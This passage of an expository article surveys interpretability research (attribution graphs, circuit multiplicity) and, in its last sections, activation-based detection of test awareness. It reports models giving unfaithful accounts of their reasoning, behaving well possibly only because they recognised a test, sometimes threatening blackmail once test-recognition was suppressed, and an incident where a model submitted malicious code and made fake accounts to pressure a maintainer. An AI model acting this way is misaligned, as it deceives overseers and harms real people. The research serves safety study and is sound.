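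Suppressing the feature for the final 6 in "36" disrupted the last-digit path but left the features for "near 92" mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing features for the approximate size of either number disrupted the rough path but left the last-digit path mostly intact. With the 6-and-9 features suppressed, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers, as expected if only the rough path remained.

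Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. They traced the answer "95" in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the different wording of the question doesn't explain why the model's explanation differs from the traced computation.

| | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 95 | the model's answer |
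| The model's account | 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | a follow-up question |
| Traced computation | near 92 and ending in 5 | graph and interventions |

Testing the model's arithmetic could not distinguish the two methods, because both give the right answer. The model's explanation of its method is also behaviour, and it needs separate evidence before anyone treats it as a description of the computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but has to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic.

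The account is partly right, because the model does combine 6 and 9 to get the final 5. It differs from the graph on the tens digit. In the schoolbook method, the tens digit depends on a carry from the ones, so disrupting the ones should disrupt it too. The "near 92" features stayed stable, which is evidence against that dependence. The answer 98 is weaker evidence, since someone who misread 36 as 39 would also get 98 by carrying. Part of the computation remains in error nodes, so the graph can't rule out a carry.

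A similar mismatch can appear in written reasoning. In another of the experiments, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine, as if it had calculated it, but the graph showed a path from the suggested 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 back to 0.8. Changing the suggestion consistently changed the final answer to match. On a problem involving the square root of 64, however, the model calculated 8 whatever the user suggested. A behavioural test could therefore reveal that the model depended on the hint, and the graph showed how it used it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing to selected steps of written reasoning to look for such mismatches.

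### What a graph leaves out

Each graph covers one prompt, though some of its features may play the same role in other prompts. The 6-and-9 feature was also active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. But features can be narrower than their labels suggest. Twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" had no "say during" feature in common.

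The graph takes attention patterns as given, so it can miss the main part of a computation. In a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends in "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output, but doesn't show that attention selected that word because it had followed "Aunt". When the model chose "(B) 1945" for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer to the letter B without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. The interventions in *Circuit Tracing* also hold attention fixed, so they can't supply the missing explanations.

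Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer, and familiar names suppress them, so a researcher explaining why the model answers a question may need to know why these features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". In other cases, error nodes hide most of the computation. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes at the prompt's tokens were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

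Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from these successes. Shi and colleagues point out that this estimate is subjective. Even in successful cases, the simplified diagrams cover only a small part of what the model does. Anthropic says it takes a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

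Two papers aim to reduce this labour. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits a fact in a model's weights and compares the graphs from before and after the edit to find the features whose role changed. *ADAG* (2026) automates the descriptions. Anthropic has also released tools that let outside researchers make graphs for open models.

### How well the substitute predicts the original

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more broadly by ablating features in the original model. The graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They also made the same changes in the corrected copy and in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph may therefore be more reliable about neighbouring steps than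 about a long chain.

The CLT may also simplify a computation that takes the original model several steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a transcoder trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT reduced this chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model strengthens the signal layer by layer, the graph does not show how.

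Ablating a single feature is often uninformative with CLTs. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that most single-feature ablations had no effect in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B because the features were redundant. This redundancy is a reason to intervene on groups of features, but group interventions don't test the graph's predictions about individual features.

Independent evidence is still limited. Shi and colleagues found no separate audit of CLTs or attribution graphs comparable to those for SAEs. *DifFRACT* (2026) extended attribution graphs to image generators and compared the graphs' predictions with the effects of single ablations in the original networks. The median rank correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69 in three models, so the graphs were informative but far from exact.

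### Graphs made from neurons

Tracing the network's own neurons also avoids a substitute's errors. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons underestimated neurons by using the MLP's output. Using the numbers inside the MLP just before it computes that output made circuits about 100 times smaller. They also used a more accurate attribution method that, like LRP, preserves the total score from layer to layer.

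They tested the circuits on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Let m be the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one. They set everything outside the circuit to its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none),

where m_none is the preference when the whole circuit is ablated as well. About 200 neurons gave a score close to 1, comparable to circuits made of SAE features. The method needs no trained substitute and has no reconstruction error, but its scores still treat attention patterns as fixed.

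This doesn't settle whether neurons are as good as CLTs, because Arora and colleagues made their numerical comparison with SAEs. Ameisen and colleagues had found CLTs clearly better than neurons, but only after setting all weakly active neurons to zero. Arora and colleagues object that nobody has reported what happens when neurons replace CLT features in the original method with nothing else changed.

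They also repeated the Dallas example in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method found 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed the same six groups as in Claude, but the match is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the neurons by hand and already knew the earlier result. The steering results are more convincing. Changing any group except "state" changed the top answer in the expected way, and suppressing "Texas" produced capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, steering a single neuron could make the model name the state instead of its capital.

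Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, showed that such interventions need better controls than random neurons. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals hardly changed the preference. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for its answer, and there was no sign that they carried information about the particular capital.

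Yavuz then tested two-step questions in three small models. To answer one question with "Scar", for example, a model must first identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a question about only the first step made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. Copying the values of random neurons never did this. The 12 neurons weren't always a unique mechanism, since either of two non-overlapping subsets was sometimes enough to produce the effect. Copying values from unrelated two-step questions also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect came from disruption rather than information about the intermediate step.

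## Networks that behave alike and compute differently

Networks can produce the same outputs from different activations. For example, the three linear networks below all compute y = x₁ + x₂ by multiplying each hidden unit's activation by its output weight and adding the results.

| Network | Hidden units | Output weights | Distance between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
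| A | x₁ and x₂ | 1 and 1 | 1.4 | 4 |
| B | 10x₁ and 0.1x₂ | 0.1 and 10 | 10 | 200 |
| C | 0.84(x₁ + x₂) | 1.19 | 0 | 2.8 |

The hidden vectors for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are √2 ≈ 1.4 apart in network A and √(10² + 0.1²) ≈ 10 apart in network B. In network C they are identical, because its one hidden unit holds only the sum. A linear probe could recover x₁ from A or B but not from C, and no behavioural test could reveal this difference.

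Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every choice of weights with which a two-layer linear network fits its training data as well as possible. They describe a representation by the dot products between the hidden vectors for each pair of inputs. They call the representation "task-specific" if the training data alone determine these dot products, and "task-agnostic" if the dot products also depend on which of the equally good sets of weights the network has. Without further constraints on the weights, the hidden vectors can vary widely while the outputs stay correct. In one example, the hidden vectors form the shape of an elephant.

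The representation becomes task-specific if the network must also have the smallest possible sum of squared weights. Let W = USVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of the function that the network computes. The weights into and out of the hidden layer are then

W₁ = R√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Rᵀ,

where R can rotate or reflect the hidden vectors but can't change their dot products. For addition, W = (1 1), S = √2 and Vᵀ = (1 1)/√2, which gives network C.

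Braun and colleagues then asked what might push a network towards such a solution. Good performance on new data doesn't, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs, since A, B and C all add up the same noise. Errors in the weights do make a difference. If every weight has a small independent error with variance σ², the output for input x has a variance of about

σ²(|h|² + |w|²|x|²),

where h is the hidden vector and w the output weights. For the input (1, 0), that is 3σ² in A, 200σ² in B and 2.1σ² in C.

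Non-linear networks can also behave the same way with different internal activations. Braun and colleagues trained one with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then rearranged its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its answers on the training set. They also enlarged trained networks without changing any output, for example by adding hidden units that had no effect on it. Most of the enlarged networks were more sensitive than the original networks to errors in their weights.

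This freedom makes networks harder to compare. When Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one linear network's activations from another's, how well this worked depended mainly on whether the representations were task-specific, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. This is another reason to be cautious about the close linear match between Yuan and Søgaard's Othello networks.

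### Traces of the order of training

Braun and colleagues chose their solutions mathematically, so their analysis doesn't show how far apart ordinary training leaves two networks. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, measured this for pairs of small image networks that started from identical weights. One network in each pair learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits, in the same order.

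Within 10,000 updates of this shared training, 16 of the 20 pairs had matched accuracy, meaning both networks scored at least 97% and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Mutlu compared their activations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 if two sets of activations have the same geometry apart from rotation and overall scale. The difference, measured as one minus the average CKA of two layers, was 0.139 in the matched pairs. In a longer experiment with five pairs, it rose from 0.153 after 10,000 updates to 0.190 after 50,000.

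The matched networks also disagreed on about 3.1% of predictions, which is a lot for networks this accurate. Across all 20 pairs at 10,000 updates, each network got about 1.5% of test images wrong and the two in each pair disagreed on 2.7%, which suggests they mostly made different mistakes. Equal accuracy is a much looser match than the one between A, B and C, so some of the difference in representation may come with a difference in behaviour.

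Both networks kept the information needed to tell digits apart. Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on the activations of one layer. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the classifiers' average accuracy differed by less than 0.1 percentage points between the two training orders. With 50 examples, the difference was about 0.6 points.

The effect also appeared when the two early phases used upright and rotated versions of all ten digits instead of different digits. But pairs of networks that differ only in how their training images were shuffled would be a useful control. Without them, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from task order and how much from any disturbance to training.

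### Several explanations of one network

A single network can also have several explanations that all pass the usual tests. One test is whether the algorithm proposed as an explanation is a causal abstraction of the network. It is if its variables correspond to parts of the network, and changing a variable affects the algorithm's output in the same way as the corresponding change to the activations affects the network's output.

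Researchers check this with interchange interventions, which are activation patches whose results the algorithm has to predict. They first run the network and the algorithm on a source input. They then run both on a base input, replacing one of the algorithm's variables and the matching network activations with their values from the source run, and compare the two outputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the outputs agree.

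Suppose a network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A researcher proposes that it does so by computing

(x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂).

For the base input (1, 1), the OR and AND variables are both 1, so the output is 0. For the source input (1, 0), the AND variable is 0. Copying that value into the base run changes the algorithm's output to 1. If the network also outputs 1 when the researcher copies the activations thought to hold the AND variable in the same way, the test succeeds for this pair. The four possible inputs form 16 pairs of base and source.

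In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tried to find every explanation of a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR with perfect accuracy when they removed the rest of the network. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to read it as a set of logic gates consistent with its activations. They also proposed two algorithms and searched for places in the network that implemented them. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, with a total of 159 perfect matches across the two.

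One circuit in a second XOR network shows where some of these readings come from. Its first two units can be read as computing NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1) and NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). A later unit can then be read equally well as computing "NAND or NOR" or as copying NAND. The two readings give different outputs only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which no input can produce. A researcher could force this combination with an intervention, but Grant and colleagues' concern about unnatural activations would then apply.

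Those two readings are hardly rival explanations, but others conflict more seriously. If the researcher chooses a higher cut-off between 0 and 1 for the same unit, the unit computes XOR itself, so the readings differ on whether the network already has its answer at that point.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when Méloux and colleagues started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had only one circuit with only one interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

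### Different circuits in language models

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for one that differs from those they have already found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

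Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the model's total. Each circuit always ranked the correct name above the incorrect one, even with all connections outside it set to zero. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in the two combined. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several distinct mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use rather than serving as backups.

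Other results suggest that the circuits share an important core. With either circuit removed, the rest of the model chose the right name about 46% of the time, no better than guessing. An independent second mechanism should have kept working, unless it depended on the 96 connections the two circuits share. Only 11 connections appeared in all of 20 circuits, but those 11 alone gave over 90% accuracy, and three of them gave 86.7%.

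Removing any one of those three connections from the full model left its accuracy above 99%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed their importance. When Chen and colleagues prohibited all three, their search found no circuit more than 80% accurate on the whole task.

The search did succeed without the three connections when the researchers separated the sentences by the order of the names. But within each group, the correct name is always in the same position, first or second, so a circuit could find it by position without working out which name is repeated.

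Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. If an answer depends roughly on a sum of many small contributions, different subsets can produce nearly the same total. Suppose 20 components each contribute 1 to the score for the right answer, and a score of 10 is enough. Any 10 components then form a working circuit, so there are 184,756 circuits of that size. Whether these count as different mechanisms or as one mechanism with redundant parts depends partly on how "mechanism" is defined.

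### Interchangeable or not

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits by what they do as well as by which connections they contain. They used a word-copying task in which the model read five words and a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and had to predict the target. They made five word sets, four from different frequency ranges and one mixed, and ran three circuit searches for each set in each of five Pythia language models, which gave 75 circuits.

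On average, circuits for different frequency ranges shared between 37% and 76% of their connections, depending on the model. To test whether common and rare words therefore use different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections found for every set of words, added those found for only one set, and measured which words benefited. Performance on other words improved 81% to 97% as much as performance on the words for which they had found the added connections.

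The researchers also swapped activations between runs on words of different frequencies. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the answer followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a common mechanism because the swaps worked best in late layers at the last position, where the activations may already contain the answer regardless of how the model found it.

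The transfer test can detect separate mechanisms. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying a word from the prompt or recalling a memorised pairing. In six of these networks, ablations had already confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Connections found for only one rule did not help with the other.

These results are strong evidence against separate mechanisms for common and rare words. They don't rule out the parallel mechanisms that Chen and colleagues propose, which would all work on the same inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results are consistent with several independent pathways but don't establish them.

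Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the researcher's choices instead of the inputs. For GPT-2 and the task with two names, Mahale combined search methods, ways of ablating, measures of success and other settings into 15,840 analyses, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. The circuits also succeeded on different examples, agreeing about 60% of the time on average. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each circuit is right. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

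Many of them were also poor circuits. A third had only ten connections, and average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on size. Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the more accurate sizes, but it says little about what accurate circuits have in common. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time and make unrelated mistakes agree on

0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

of examples, yet their kappa is 0. GPT-2 itself hardly ever gets these examples wrong, so the low kappa may reflect how incomplete circuits fail rather than how the model succeeds.

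The number of alternatives may also depend on the model's confidence in its answer. For the two-step questions described earlier, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. On the question about *The Lion King*, changing the preferred answer took four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

Non-overlapping subsets could each change the answer in 13 of 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred its original answer, but in only 4 of 13 cases where its preference was strong. This result is tentative because Yavuz chose the cutoff between slight and strong preference after seeing some of the data, and the two groups contained different questions.

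Simple arithmetic could produce the pattern, since the neurons' effects roughly added up. If each of the 12 neurons reduced the model's preference by 1, any four could reverse a preference that started at 3, and the group would contain three separate sets of four. Reversing a preference that started at 7 would take eight neurons, and any two sets of eight would overlap. The same neurons would therefore look like a replaceable mechanism on the first question and a unique one on the second.

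### What to require of an explanation

One response is to stop requiring that an explanation be unique and ask only whether it makes good predictions or helps people control the network. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions might work through pathways that are normally dormant. Wu and colleagues replied that people can still use explanations found this way to predict and control the network.

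Whether this response works depends on what the explanation is for. Networks A and B are interchangeable for someone who only wants to predict their outputs. But adding 1 to the second hidden unit raises the output by 1 in A and by 10 in B, so someone who wants to steer one of the networks needs to know which one it is.

Another response is to add criteria, such as preferring simpler explanations. This would eliminate many candidates, but more than one remained in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues. They also question whether a completely different explanation should be rejected because it needs one more unit. Simplicity can also conflict with accuracy, since the three-connection circuit in GPT-2 gets about 13% of examples wrong that the full model gets right.

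Méloux and colleagues think a stricter use of causal abstraction could help. IIA tests only the activations matched to the algorithm's variables. Under full causal abstraction, an explanation must also account for the rest of the network's state, and it would need a causal justification for anything it left out.

Researchers can also require a circuit to reproduce more of the model's behaviour. With one search method, Chen and colleagues found circuits that overlapped by as little as 6% when the search rewarded only choosing the right name. When it rewarded matching the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap rose to 34%, so the search could still produce very different circuits.

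How a circuit is tested also affects the results. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in a circuit, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points, so a very incomplete circuit could seem almost complete.

Analyses would still often differ if researchers agreed on one setting. Mahale turned each circuit into a standard statement about which layers contribute most and how many components are involved, the kind a company might include in technical documentation under the EU AI Act. Two analyses chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time. When the measure of success, the most influential setting, was fixed, they still differed 59% of the time.

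A third response is to describe the whole class of equivalent mechanisms. The equations of Braun and colleagues do this exactly for two-layer linear networks. For language models, researchers have to sample from the class. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times and keeping the connections that most runs find. In their copying experiments on models with more than 70 million parameters, keeping only the connections found for all five sets of words lost some accuracy. Keeping those found for at least three sets recovered at least 99% of that loss. An attribution graph may also be only one of several adequate accounts of how a model processes a prompt, so repeating the analysis would help there.

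Such a description is most useful when the members of the class agree on something. In Mahale's experiment, the most common statement was that early layers contribute most, and the second most common was that late layers do. Even among circuits of the same size, two analyses gave different answers about which layers contribute most 27% of the time. The figure for random circuits was 38%, so the search found some information about location, but not enough to determine which layers contribute most.

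Mahale proposes that anyone who makes a claim about a circuit should list the analyses a competent researcher could defend and report what share of them support the claim. The most lenient threshold in the study is 80% support, and the most common claim about GPT-2 had 41%.

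## What activations add to transcripts in safety tests

Two language models can behave equally well in a safety test for different reasons. One may avoid harm in any setting, while the other behaves well because it has recognised the test. A transcript may not distinguish them, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, even in its written reasoning.

When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it used a simulated scenario to test whether the model would blackmail an engineer. In the scenario, the model learns that the engineer, Kyle, is going to retire it and that he is having an affair. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But a text generated from its activations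 included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

If Opus 4.6 behaved well because it recognised the test, the run is weak evidence of how it would treat a real engineer. Establishing this means finding out whether the model's activations represented the situation as a test, and whether that recognition caused the good behaviour.

### Turning an activation into text

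The text came from a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation vector and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English rather than a list of feature activations. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- The *activation verbalizer* receives one activation vector h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. It doesn't see the transcript.
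- The *activation reconstructor* reads only the description and returns a vector ĥ. It consists of the model's layers up to the one that h came from, plus a final linear step.

Training tries to make ĥ as close as possible to h. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write the kinds of description that led to accurate reconstructions. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

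FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions leave out a fair amount.

This objective doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. The verbalizer and reconstructor could in principle develop a private code, and some early runs produced garbled text while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries by another Claude model, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far during reinforcement learning.

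As a check, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the words. Training the verbalizer on the starting summaries may still have introduced biases, since those summaries reflected another model's guesses about what the activations contained.

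### Test awareness that the model doesn't mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for test awareness in each transcript by generating descriptions for 50 random tokens of the model's response. Another model judged whether each description referred to a test, and they counted a transcript as showing test awareness if at least one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge 97% of the time.

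Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports this measure of test awareness for 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. In ten of them, more than 5% of transcripts counted as test-aware, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The rate was 16% for a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, 26% for the common coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and below 1% for real conversations on claude.ai. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the coding tool Claude Code, the measure flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

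A rate of 26% doesn't mean that the model was 26% confident of being in a test, nor that it was thinking about tests for a quarter of the time. Suppose that one description in a thousand mentions a test by mistake, and that these mistakes are independent. Then

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

of transcripts will count as test-aware. A rate of 26% requires only about six such descriptions in a thousand. The difference between evaluations and real use is more informative than either figure alone, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for such comparisons.

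The measure can also miss awareness. Across the blackmail evaluation, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model itself mentioned a test. One reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. But when the researchers checked the descriptions right next to the model's mentions of a test, those didn't refer to one either. A low rate is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test.

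### What the checks support

Because nobody can directly observe whether a model thinks it is in a test, the researchers changed things that should make it more or less likely to think so, and checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction.

In one experiment, researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just run the experiment. Test awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences could have been due to chance. In another experiment, they computed a steering vector from the difference between a prompt that said the model was being tested and a similar prompt that didn't. Adding the vector raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness. Both effects appeared even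 where the model never mentioned a test.

Neither experiment is conclusive alone. Steering changes the same activations that the verbalizer reads, so it mainly shows that the verbalizer can detect the direction that was added. Rewriting a prompt leaves the activations natural but also makes the prompt stop looking like a benchmark question, and a verbalizer might respond to that look alone. The judge's instructions were meant to exclude descriptions that mentioned only a task's format. Together with the difference between evaluations and real use, the results make it likely that the descriptions track something in the activations about being tested. Test awareness could then be decoded from the activations, but the model might not use it.

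Another experiment tested whether changing the content of a description could change the model's behaviour. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward, though the NLA descriptions did mention it. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the old and new versions into vectors. They then added the difference between the vectors to the model's activations at one token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. However, small changes to the prompt's wording could also change the model's behaviour.

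### False statements in the descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has read. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about a hungry rabbit, one description included the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. The rate of these errors stayed roughly level throughout training.

Readers can catch these errors by looking at the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found some signs of which statements to trust:

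- Statements about the general theme of a text are more often true than statements about names, quotations and other details.
- Statements that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more often true.
- Deleting a true statement from a description usually harms reconstruction more than deleting a false one. This holds on average but is too noisy to settle whether a particular statement is true.

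The researchers established these patterns for statements about the text. A transcript can't confirm a statement about what the model is thinking, such as the one about a constructed scenario. The verbalizer is a complete language model and may add conclusions that the activation doesn't contain. For example, an activation might represent only an affair, a shutdown and a chance of blackmail, and the verbalizer might add "safety test" because it has learned that such stories are often tests. Accurate reconstruction wouldn't rule this out, because the reconstructor is also a copy of the model and could infer the same story from "safety test".

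The descriptions therefore need to be checked against other evidence, and in some cases the researchers found evidence that agreed. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had identified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

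### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

The best causal evidence comes from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and another tool. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises this research on internal representations that a model could put into words if asked. The title refers to a theory of consciousness in which a small shared "workspace" makes information available to many parts of the brain, but the evidence about safety tests doesn't depend on comparing models to brains.

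*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change to the activation h at position t would affect the final layer's vector at that position and every later one. They average the results over many positions and a thousand prompts:

J = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)], for t′ ≥ t.

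The method then applies the logit lens to Jh instead of the activation h to get a score for each word. Multiplying by J accounts for the layers that the logit lens skips. Because J is an average, the highest-scoring words are those that the activation makes more likely in general, not only in the current text.

The lens gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction, which researchers can add, remove or swap. When they asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, it answered 6, although neither word appeared in the prompt. At least in this case, the model used the direction the lens had found to produce its answer.

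In the blackmail scenario, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before Sonnet 4.5 wrote anything. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. When the researchers switched off the patterns for words connected with tests, including "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", and reran the scenario, Sonnet 4.5 sometimes threatened blackmail.

This result goes further than the NLA measurements because changing the representation also changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic cautiously concludes that the model may have behaved well partly because it detected that it was being tested. The full paper makes the stronger claim that such interventions reveal malicious tendencies that were otherwise hidden.

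The stronger reading depends on the assumption that switching off the patterns removed only the model's recognition of the test. But when the researchers removed all the most active J-lens patterns, the model still wrote fluently but lost almost all of its multi-step reasoning. Removing a few patterns could also impair its judgement about blackmail, and the intervention would then have created the bad behaviour rather than revealed it. Removing equally strong patterns unrelated to tests would help to distinguish these two possibilities. Grant and colleagues' concern also applies, because a model that reads such a contrived story without any sense that it is fictional may be in a state that no real input would produce.

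The lens also misses ideas that don't correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Switching off the patterns it finds may therefore leave some recognition of the test in place. None of this establishes why Opus 4.6 spared Kyle, and researchers would have to repeat the intervention on that model to find out.

### Telling the model that its target is real

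Researchers can also study the question at the input level, by giving a model evidence that a situation is real and observing what it does. An incident in July 2026 gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) a pressing reason to try this. AISI was testing the hacking skills of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, which had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

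In the worst incident, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm. The model called its targets "personas", so it may have attacked them because it thought they were part of the simulation. When AISI first described the incident in August, it could not yet tell to what extent the model had believed this.

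Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident from just before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, a summary of the work so far periodically replaces the full conversation. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator answering its commands so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked whether the attack would harm a real person.

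With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But the edits did not make it attack any less often when it continued the task, and with all 16 it attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). This shows that changes to the summary could affect its behaviour, even though facts about the maintainer had not stopped the attack.

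If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it lacked evidence that the maintainer was real, the edits should have stopped it. The replay therefore counts against that explanation, but it doesn't show what the model represented while attacking. The model may have recognised that the maintainer was real and attacked anyway, not considered whether the maintainer was real, or found a reason to dismiss the evidence.

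The model's statements give some support to the last possibility. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers found clearly invalid arguments only for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They describe this as a form of motivated reasoning, but acknowledge that they rely on statements from the model they are investigating.

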